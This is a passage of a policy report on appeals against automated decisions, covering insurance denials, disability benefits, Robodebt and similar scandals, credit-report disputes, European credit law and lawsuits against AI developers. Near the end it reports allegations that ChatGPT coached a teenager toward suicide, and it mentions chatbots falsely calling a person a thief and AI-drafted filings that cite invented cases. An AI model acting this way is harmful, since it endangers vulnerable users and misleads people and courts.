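People who buy their own insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appear to appeal far less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied claims from doctors and hospitals in the insurers' networks, and at least 262,982 appeals, or 0.3% of denials. Insurers upheld 165,863 of the appealed denials. KFF gives that as 66%, but its counts give 63%, so patients won between 34% and 37% of their appeals. Insurers reversed about one in every 875 denials.

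These figures overstate how passive people are. They count claims for payment after treatment, many of which fail for reasons no patient would contest. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% were a lack of medical necessity. Some doctors also got paid after filing a new claim, but the old one stayed in the data as a denial.

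Appeal rates are much higher in surveys than in claims data. The Commonwealth Fund, a health-research foundation, surveyed more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance. Unell (2026), in the patient newsletter *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, reports that 21% said an insurer had denied coverage to them or a family member in the past year, and that about half of those had appealed. The survey and the claims data could both be right, because people probably remember the denials that mattered to them and forget, or never hear about, rejected duplicate bills.

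Newer figures seem to show Medicare Advantage patients winning appeals less often. Federal rules now require insurers to publish the results of prior-authorisation appeals on their websites, starting with those for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans.

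The drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may be due entirely to a change in method. The 2024 figure pools all the appeals that insurers reported. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. KFF also had to weight each company's percentage by its number of members, because insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

An invented example shows how much weighting can change the overturn rate. Two insurers have a million members each. One receives 1,000 appeals and overturns 40% of the denials, and the other receives 9,000 and overturns 90%. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85%, but weighting the two insurers' rates by membership gives 65%.

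The two marketplace figures aren't comparable either, because the 43% is for requests made before treatment and the 34% to 37% is for bills sent afterwards.

The gap between Medicare Advantage and the other programmes in 2025 could have a real cause, however. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers look harder at appeals. Marketplace patients have to request an outside review themselves, and in 2024 they did so for only about 4% of the denials that insurers upheld.

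### Disability benefits

People appeal much more often when they are refused a disability benefit. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is an American benefit for disabled and older people with little money. Of the adults who applied for SSI because of a disability in 2022 and were initially refused, 39.7% appealed, according to the Social Security Administration's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2025 SSI Annual Report*.

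Many of those appeals were still open when the agency compiled its figures, so claims from 2019 show the results better. The government initially refused 911,960 of them, and 366,927 claimants appealed. The first stage is a reconsideration, in which another official reviews the file, and 10.4% of these succeeded. The Social Security Administration's tables also show that 72.3% of the claimants who were refused again went further, usually to a hearing before a judge, and that claimants won 38.2% of the decisions at that level. In all, about 128,000 claims succeeded on appeal, which is 35% of those appealed but only 14% of those initially refused, because about 545,000 claimants never appealed.

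The insurance programme for disabled workers provides some of the best evidence for appeals. In the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024*, an average of 29% of people who applied from 2014 to 2023 eventually received the benefit. About nine of those 29 percentage points came from reconsiderations and hearings, so nearly a third of the successful applicants would have received nothing if they had accepted the initial denial.

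Disability claimants have a lot to gain from persisting, since the benefit may be their main income for years. American lawyers can also take a share of the back payments if they win, so a claimant doesn't need money to hire one. A patient who wants an insurer to pay for a scan has no back payments to share with a lawyer.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Personal Independence Payment (PIP) to help with the extra costs of disability. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the department to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions from 2021 to 2025. For every 1,000 of them, the results were roughly as follows:

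| Stage | Number per 1,000 initial decisions |
|---|---|
| Claimant asks for a reconsideration | 200 |
| DWP changes the award after reconsidering | 32 |
| Claimant appeals to the tribunal | 70 |
| DWP gives way before the hearing | 13 |
| Tribunal overturns the decision | 30 |

About 75 in every 1,000 decisions therefore changed. Just over half of the 1,000 original decisions had granted an award, though some of those claimants thought it was too low.

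Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard, while DWP changed only 16% of those it reconsidered. Part of the difference is selection, because people with weak cases tend to drop out. But so do some people with good ones. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, calculates that 30% to 40% of those who ask for a reconsideration are refused and never appeal. If everyone who asked for one could have gone directly to the tribunal instead, it might have received at least three times as many cases, according to IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*

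PIP claimants have also become less likely to challenge decisions. Between 2019–20 and 2025–26, reconsideration requests fell from slightly over 40% of initial refusals to slightly over 30%, and the share of people who appealed after an unsuccessful reconsideration fell from 52% to 44%. Claimants' success rate at the tribunal fell from 76% to 65%, although it should have risen if only the weaker cases had dropped out. It is unclear from these figures whether DWP became better at making decisions or some people with strong cases gave up.

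### Why people accept a refusal

Many people don't know that they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured American adults believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% knew.

Even people who know they can appeal may not do so if the process is difficult. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public-policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan distinguish the burdens of learning about a public programme, complying with its rules, and dealing with it psychologically, including stress and stigma. An appeal involves all three. A patient may have to find out which form to file, get a letter from a busy doctor and argue with a company while ill. The obstacles tend to be greatest for those who most need the benefit. Someone claiming PIP for severe depression, for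 example, has to manage the same paperwork as everyone else.

Some people are afraid that an appeal will make things worse. DWP and the tribunal can reduce a PIP award as well as raise it, so a claimant who appeals for a higher award could end up with a lower one. Patients also have to worry about the bill. Unell reports that some people in the Commonwealth Fund survey had a medical provider threaten to send their unpaid bills to debt collectors while they waited for the insurer's answer. About 43% said a denied claim had led to medical debt.

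Long delays make an appeal less worthwhile. The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* gives an average of 226 days for a first decision on a disability claim and 241 days for a reconsideration. Hearings took another 265 days on average, the lowest in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). Someone who waited the average time at each stage would get a judge's decision after about two years.

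Trials on claiming benefits suggest that better letters could lead more people to appeal. The economists Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the American tax authority to write to about 35,000 people who had not claimed a tax credit they appeared to qualify for and had ignored an earlier letter. About 14% claimed after receiving another copy of the standard notice, and about 23% after receiving a simpler one. These people only had to return a form to get the money, which is much easier than disputing a refusal. But an agency could run the same trial with its refusal letters at very little cost, for example by enclosing an appeal form with half of them.

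An agency can also do more of the work of an appeal itself. In 2019 DWP began contacting PIP claimants who had asked for a reconsideration to collect further evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the rise was due to the calls, and the share has since fallen back to 26%. Medicare Advantage goes further. Once someone has made a first appeal, a denial that is upheld goes automatically to an outside reviewer, so a patient who is too ill or discouraged to appeal again still gets a second opinion.

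### Three automated systems

Low appeal rates are more dangerous when a computer makes the same mistake thousands of times. This happened in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, even though people had a right to appeal throughout.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat a missing reply as proof of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the program had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them, or about 20,900. Estimates of the total number of people wrongly accused, including in cases that staff had handled, are about 40,000.

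Michigan's claimants had thirty days to appeal. Many missed the deadline because the agency had sent its notices to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer used, and they learned of the accusations only when the state took their tax refunds or part of their wages. People who appealed in time could clear their names, but the agency kept using the program to accuse others. In 2015, after workers and a trade union sued in federal court, the agency stopped relying on the program alone to decide fraud cases. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court allowed people to claim damages for violations of their rights, and the state settled for $20 million.

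Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone received benefits for six months without working, then earned A$26,000 from a job in the other six. The government treated that person as earning A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, including the months without work, and so claimed a debt that didn't exist. The person then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

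Australians who appealed did win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, and later decided several more cases the same way. A challenge in a higher court would have produced a public judgment on the whole scheme, but the government did not bring one. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn about them. The government cancelled the debts of those who had won and kept sending out new ones. It did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a client of the state-funded Victoria Legal Aid.

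The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters. An early estimate was 26,000 families, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The authority used software to select applications for checks, and a foreign nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Officials then demanded a full year's benefits back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

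Appeals by Dutch parents mostly failed. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted that the law required full repayment even for a small mistake. Parents often couldn't see their complete files, which made it harder to show that they had done nothing wrong. Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the families kept pursuing the matter until a parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

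Better software would not have been enough in the Netherlands, because officials and judges caused much of the harm. Dutch appeals failed because the reviewers applied the same harsh rule as the agency. In Australia, the reviewers got the law right, but the government did not have to apply their rulings to other people. Requiring the government to publish such rulings, and to suspend a method once a tribunal had rejected it, might have ended Robodebt more than two years earlier. Abiri's proposed register of appeals and rule changes would help for the same reason. In Michigan, many of the accused never saw a notice, so it would have been safer to forbid the agency to collect any money until a person had checked the case and reached the claimant.

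All three systems would probably have failed a simple test before launch. In Michigan, 93% of the program's fraud findings were wrong, so staff could have found the problem by checking twenty of them by hand.

### Appeals written with AI

Chatbots could make appealing easier. In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) encourages patients to use AI against insurers that use it to deny care. A language model can explain a denial letter, find the relevant part of a policy and draft a reply in minutes. Unell gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI scan. If a California regulator has already overturned such a decision, the tool can reuse the regulator's reasoning.

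American health data can't yet show whether these tools are raising appeal rates. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 11.7% of denials in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so the rate didn't rise as chatbots became popular. Both years predate today's models, and insurers don't have to include the number of appeals in the figures they published for 2025.

Britain's social security tribunal received 46,000 benefit appeals between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). AI may have contributed to the rise, but the Department for Work and Pensions has also been working through a backlog of reconsiderations, a step people must complete before they can appeal. Since October 2025 the department has cleared more reconsiderations than it has received, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal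 Independence Payment*. In the three months to April 2026 it completed 91,000, 42% more than a year earlier, while new requests rose by 10%.

That could account for much of the 52% rise in PIP appeals, but it doesn't explain the 48% rise in appeals over Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The official statistics don't record whether an appellant used AI, so AI's share of the increase is still unknown.

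If AI were producing large numbers of hopeless appeals, tribunals should eventually overturn a smaller share of decisions. In the latest quarter they overturned 67% of the PIP decisions they ruled on, one percentage point more than a year earlier. But the average case took 37 weeks, so people lodged most of these appeals before the surge, and the rate in 2027 will be more informative.

More patients could win their appeals even if the overturn rate fell. Suppose AI doubled the number of Medicare Advantage appeals to 944,000 and half of the additional ones succeeded. The overturn rate would fall from 80.7% to about 65%, but 236,000 more appeals would succeed.

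Experience in Britain's employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, is less encouraging. The law firm Penningtons complains in *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* that workers without a lawyer used to submit a short account in their own words, but can now turn a few bullet points into many pages of legal language, and the other side spends hours looking for the real complaint. HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk* reports that some submissions cite irrelevant or invented cases. Both sources write mainly for employers, who have an interest in describing claims as a nuisance. Still, tribunals have to read the same pages, and an invented precedent can damage a good case. A short form that asks what the decision-maker got wrong and what evidence proves it would leave less room for chatbot padding.

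The bodies that hear appeals were already struggling. The IFS estimates that the social security tribunal would have needed about 13% more capacity to keep its backlog from growing between 2021–22 and 2024–25. In the latest quarter, the tribunal received 46,000 cases and closed 31,000, so it would have needed to close nearly 50% more to keep up. At the end of June it had 129,000 open cases, which would take more than a year to clear at that pace even if nobody else appealed.

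Organisations can use AI to make decisions faster too. In January 2026 the American government began testing it for prior authorisation of selected services in traditional Medicare in six states. If it becomes easier for agencies and insurers to refuse people and for those people to appeal, tribunals and reviewers will have to handle the extra disputes. Charging an agency for each appeal it loses would pay for some of that work and give the agency a reason to check evidence, such as a doctor's letter, before refusing a claim.

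## How disputes and appeals work in consumer credit

Rights against automated decisions are older in consumer credit than in any other field. Lenders were using statistical scores to decide who could borrow long before general-purpose models existed, and Americans have had a legal right to dispute the data in their credit files since the 1970s.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, saw her credit score fall by roughly 85 points after her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan appeared on her credit report. ProPublica (2026), an investigative news organisation, describes how she spent most of 2025 trying nearly every remedy the law offers.

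### From a refusal to a lawsuit

Under US federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act governs the lender's decision, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the data used to make it.

Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision, according to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees lenders and credit bureaus. A lender that refuses must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The lender has to name the main things that counted against the applicant, such as too much existing debt. Saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough, according to the rule quoted in a bankers' forum thread, *Reg B Adverse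 Action*.

If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the credit bureau that supplied the report. The three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile these reports from data that lenders send them. The applicant has 60 days to get a free copy and can dispute anything in it during that time or later.

The bureau must send the dispute and all relevant information to the lender that supplied the data, investigate reasonably, and report the result. It has 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time, according to Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024). The bureau must correct or delete any item that is wrong or that it can't verify. A lender that no longer has its records therefore loses the dispute, which is close to the burden of proof that Hirsbrunner and colleagues want for AI decisions.

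Consumers who are still dissatisfied can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and requires an answer. They can also sue, and if they win, they can recover lawyers' fees as well as losses, so a lawyer may take a case over a fairly small sum.

Sheppard disputed the loan with the bureaus twice, then complained to the CFPB in June. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt was hers, without addressing her documents. In December she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion sent a postcard saying it didn't believe the request had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

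Consumer Reports describes two appeals-court rulings from 2023 that show what such a lawsuit can achieve. In *Sessa v. TransUnion*, TransUnion argued that it had accurately repeated what a car-finance company told it. The court held that a credit bureau can still be liable if the error is objective and easy to verify. In *Milgram v. JPMorgan Chase*, an employee had opened a credit card in her employer's name, run up tens of thousands of dollars of debt, and been convicted of fraud. The employer still lost the case, because consumers can't sue a lender for supplying false information, only for investigating a dispute unreasonably, and the court found Chase's investigation reasonable.

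### Correcting the data but not the judgement

A dispute can correct a record that wrongly shows a payment as late, but it can't help someone who accepts that one payment was late and thinks the lender's model gives it far too much weight. The credit bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it, and the refusal notice must state this, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures*. Even after a successful dispute, the lender doesn't have to reconsider, so the applicant has to apply again.

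The lender's reasons mostly provide recourse by telling an applicant what to change before the next application. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* gives another purpose, protecting against discrimination. A discrimination claim is the main way to challenge the lender's judgement itself, and it has become harder to bring. In April 2026 the CFPB removed from its regulation all references to disparate impact, the theory under which a lender can be liable for a policy that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The change took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Software can disadvantage a racial group even without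 data on applicants' race, and disparate impact was the theory best suited to that problem.

The CFPB also warned lenders in a 2022 circular that they couldn't use an algorithm if it was too complex for them to give accurate reasons for its refusals. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 as one of 67 guidance documents, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal isn't necessarily final, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

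### How many files are wrong

The best study of credit report errors is more than a decade old. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public, and a researcher reviewed each person's reports with them. One in four found a possible error that might affect their credit score, and one in five got at least one error corrected. Most of the errors did little damage, but about one person in twenty had a mistake serious enough that they might pay more for a loan or insurance. If roughly 200 million Americans have credit files, that is about 10 million people.

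Later surveys are less thorough. Consumer Reports ran the three in the table and also gives the results of the 2021 survey.

| Study | Who looked for errors | Share who found one |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2012 | Representative sample, each with a researcher's help | About 25%, counting only errors that might affect a score |
| Consumer Reports, January 2021 | Representative sample, among those who had ever checked | 12% |
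| Consumer Reports, October 2023 | Representative sample, among those who had ever checked | 11% |
| Consumer Reports, 2024 | Volunteers who checked for the survey | 44%, or 27% for errors about debts |

The 44% figure is probably too high for the whole population, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. The 11% and 12% figures are probably too low, because they depend on people noticing errors on their own and remembering them. The FTC's participants found errors about twice as often, and the help they received may explain much of the difference. That help may also explain why four in five of the FTC participants who filed disputes got some change to their report, while 57% in the 2021 survey got their errors corrected.

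### Who disputes, and what the bureaus do

*Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021) examined about five million anonymised credit records for the CFPB. Of the accounts opened between 2012 and 2019, lenders had marked 0.5% of store cards, about 0.8% of car and student loans, and 2.1% of general credit cards as disputed by the end of 2019. These figures understate the true rate because the records are quarterly snapshots from one bureau and miss any dispute that opened and closed between snapshots. On average, the disputed accounts had been on people's reports for more than two years before the dispute appeared.

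People with poor credit scores disputed more often. In neighbourhoods with a Black majority, 2.8% of car loans had a dispute, compared with 0.8% in neighbourhoods with a white majority, and Sandler still found some disparities after accounting for age, score and local income. The obstacles to benefit appeals would suggest the opposite pattern. These borrowers may suffer more errors, or lenders may refuse them more often, and each refusal comes with a notice to check their file. If the notices cause the additional disputes, that is encouraging for anyone designing a right to contest AI decisions, because notices cost little to send.

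The number of disputes is enormous. Equifax alone handles about 765,000 a month, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), a settlement in which Equifax neither admitted nor denied the agency's findings. The settlement describes how a dispute travelled through the company:

1. A consumer who disputed an item online chose from a short list of descriptions, which covered less than a quarter of the codes Equifax used internally.
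2. Equifax sent the lender a form with one or two numeric codes, perhaps a line of text, and any documents the consumer had supplied.
3. The lender replied with a two-digit code meaning that the information was accurate, or that Equifax should change or delete it.
4. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax did what the lender's code indicated without any review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it.

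Equifax's staff didn't look at most of the documents people uploaded. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days without new evidence, company policy was to presume the later disputes frivolous, even though the person might have been repeating the complaint because the earlier investigations were so poor.

ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 employees in 2021 to answer disputes covering 38 million items. That is about 222,000 items per employee, or 32 seconds per item over a working year of 2,000 hours. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

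The right to dispute credit data is weaker in practice than it looks on paper. The bureaus met the deadline largely by automating the investigation, so the company that supplied the disputed data usually decided whether it was correct. Consumers also cannot punish a careless bureau by leaving, because the bureaus' customers are lenders and nobody can opt out of having a file.

### Complaints to the regulator

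Complaints to the CFPB used to give people some leverage. In 2025 the agency received 6.6 million complaints, up from about 352,000 in 2019, and 5.8 million of them concerned credit reports or similar records, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). These figures count complaints, and one person can file against up to four companies at once, although the National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) refers to 5 million people complaining about the credit bureaus.

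Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, typically a correction, in 40% of the credit-reporting complaints they received. They closed 51% with only an explanation. Results varied widely between bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's held fairly steady.

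The timing suggests that supervision made the difference. Equifax signed its settlement, which included a $15 million payment and five years of obligations, just before President Trump took office in January 2025. The CFPB's new leadership then stopped most of the agency's work and dropped a case against TransUnion. Similarly, the share of complaints that the three bureaus reported fixing had fallen from nearly 25% in 2019 to under 2% in 2021, according to the National Association of Realtors, and rose again after the CFPB publicly criticised them in 2022.

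The bureaus' explanation is that many complaints now come from credit-repair firms that charge customers to challenge accurate information. The agency agrees that this is a serious problem and adds that AI tools now file complaints on people's behalf. It also says the bureaus have used different definitions of relief, so some of Experian's fall could reflect a change in labelling. But abuse alone is a weak explanation for the gap between the bureaus, because people often complain about all three together. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 on suspicion of fraud, and one national bureau accounted for more than 90% of them.

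The total number of corrections rose. The CFPB reports that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. But the result of a complaint depended heavily on which bureau held the error.

Complaining to the CFPB has since become harder. Early in 2026 the agency added three notices that people must click through before complaining about a credit report, and it now tells them to dispute the error with the bureau first. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports that it announced further changes on 24 June, including two-factor authentication and standard definitions for companies' responses. The agency is also considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't disputed the error first. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes a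 proposal to cut the team that handles complaints by 40% from its size at the start of 2025.

Asking people to try the bureau first is reasonable in principle, but someone has to verify that they did. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of the people complaining about errors said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Experian's records were consistent with this, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. If the bureaus' own records decided who was eligible to complain, TransUnion could turn away roughly two-thirds of the people who say they tried the bureau first.

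### The European route

European law lets borrowers challenge the judgement as well as the data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions, which applies to lending, but for years it was unclear which company had to honour that right when one calculated the score and another refused the loan.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023) that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender in Germany had turned down an applicant because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline. It treated the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The court reasoned that if only the lender were considered to have made a decision, the borrower would have no way to get an explanation, because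 the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

Under American law, a credit bureau's statement that it didn't make the lending decision is a complete answer. In Europe, a scoring company can't rely on that answer if lenders nearly always follow its score. The European ruling helps a borrower less if the lender actually weighs the score against other evidence.

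In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling (C-203/22) of February 2025, the court explained what such a company must disclose. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see.

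But a counterfactual explanation of that kind is a poor way to find errors in the data, so a borrower should also ask for the data.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) goes further for most consumer loans up to €100,000, though it doesn't cover mortgages. Whenever the assessment of whether someone can repay involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation, give their own view, and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell applicants about this right. Unlike the GDPR, the directive doesn't require the decision to be based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the review by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. But the directive sets no deadline for the review, and the reviewer can work for the same lender.

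Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. The directive takes effect through those laws, so if a country is late, its borrowers can't simply enforce the new right against a private bank.

There seem to be no EU-wide figures on how often borrowers contest a credit decision under the GDPR or how often they win, and the directive's right is too new to have produced any. Borrowers have a stronger right in law in Europe than in the United States, but there is far more evidence about how the US right works.

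### What a general-purpose model lacks

Credit disputes work as well as they do because the law entitles a borrower to notice of a refusal, access to their file, a named company to take a dispute to, and the removal of any item not verified by a deadline.

The disability claimant has some of these. She knows that she was refused and which agency refused her, but she has no equivalent of the credit report. A legislature could fix that by copying the American notice, so that the agency would have to enclose the model's summary of her file with its refusal and explain how to correct it. The appeal would still need a reviewer who reads her doctor's letter, unlike Equifax's staff, who did not read most uploaded documents.

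A teacher whom a chatbot falsely describes as a thief has less recourse than a borrower with an error in her credit file. Nobody has refused the teacher anything, so she gets no notice, and there is no file for her to inspect. A credit bureau can delete a false debt because it is a separate entry in a database, but a language model's false statement may not be stored that way. The model generates it from its parameters, perhaps in response to one wording of a question and not another. The provider can block answers about her name, but that would also affect everyone who shares it. The provider may also have no reliable way to verify that the error is gone.

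A user whose legitimate request a model refuses knows about the refusal and usually knows which company is responsible. But there is often no wrong data to correct. The model or filter has classified the request as dangerous, and the user disagrees. American credit law barely covers that kind of disagreement, so the European right to a human review is the better precedent. The victim of a cloned voice has none of the four, and no version of the credit system would help him.

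AI companies could adopt one arrangement from consumer credit. The credit bureaus jointly own e-OSCAR, a system that sends disputes to the lenders that supplied the data. A lender that finds a mistake must notify the other national bureaus to which it sent the same information. A similar system could send reports of faulty summaries to a model's provider and the other agencies using the model, provided that it passed on the evidence itself and reviewers had more than 32 seconds to read it.

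## Whether liability reaches the developers of models

Rebecca Sheppard could sue the credit bureaus because an American statute specifically sets out their duties to her. People injured by a general-purpose model mostly have to rely on older law about careless companies and defective products. If they win, they get compensation, and the developer has to change the model or expect to pay again. A lawsuit over one death can therefore lead a developer to add limits to a model that millions of people use.

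### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a young man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his parents sue the developer in an American court. To prove negligence, they must show that the company owed their son a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused his death. They need records of what the company tested before release and which warnings it ignored, but the company holds those records. A court can order the company to hand them over, though often only after the case survives a motion to dismiss, in which the company argues that it should win even if everything in the complaint is true.

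A design-defect claim is about the product rather than the company's conduct. In many states, the parents would have to describe a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have made the product safer. This is fairly simple for a ladder, because an engineer can build a better one and test it. For a chatbot, the alternative might be to end any conversation about suicide. The company would reply that other users need those conversations, but the court would hear far less about those users than about the one death.

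Most of the private cases against OpenAI are in California, where a design defect is easier to prove. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Even under strict liability, parents who bring a product case over a child's death must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. American law goes further for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and makes the company pay for the damage however careful it was. No American court seems to have put training or running an AI model in that category.

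All of these claims require proof of causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death, although they make exceptions, such as for a hospital that neglects a suicidal patient. Statistics don't help much either. Suppose that 100 people in a group of vulnerable users would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 130 die with it. The chatbot is responsible for 30 deaths, but the chance that any particular death is one of them is about 23%. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 130 families would lose if they had only these statistics.

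Conversation records can be evidence for either side in a dispute over a particular death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. In its defence, OpenAI said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if all of that is true, a jury could find that the chatbot made matters worse.

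### Europe's new product rules

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Its recitals mention AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI argues in the California cases that ChatGPT is a software-based service, not a product. That argument would be much weaker in Europe.

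A European developer might argue instead that a chatbot's answer is only information, which the recitals say is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed harmful advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. But a claimant can reply that the defect is in the software that generated the answer. The courts have not settled this.

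A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, the safety rules that apply to it, and the needs of the people it is meant for. Foreseeable use can include some misuse. It probably includes a child lying about their age to a chatbot, but may not include someone spending seven hours finding a jailbreak.

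The directive also deals with evidence that only the developer holds. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.

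A further presumption could matter more for AI. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty because the product is technically complex, it can be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Under this presumption, the parents in the invented case wouldn't have to explain how a neural network produced a particular sentence. They would still need evidence that the chatbot was likely to have contributed to the death, so a 23% chance wouldn't be enough.

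The directive covers far fewer harms than it does products:

| Person affected | Main loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| User harmed by conversations with a chatbot | Death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Father deceived by a cloned voice | Money | No |
| Disability claimant | Missed payments | No |
| Teacher falsely called a thief | Reputation | No |
| Company whose computers an AI system damages | Business losses | No, because only individuals can claim |

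A person in one of the last four rows might have a claim under the directive if the events also caused a medically recognised psychological injury. Otherwise they depend on national law, where they usually have to prove fault. The directive therefore mainly helps people who are physically or psychologically injured, and most victims of fraud or wrong decisions cannot claim under it.

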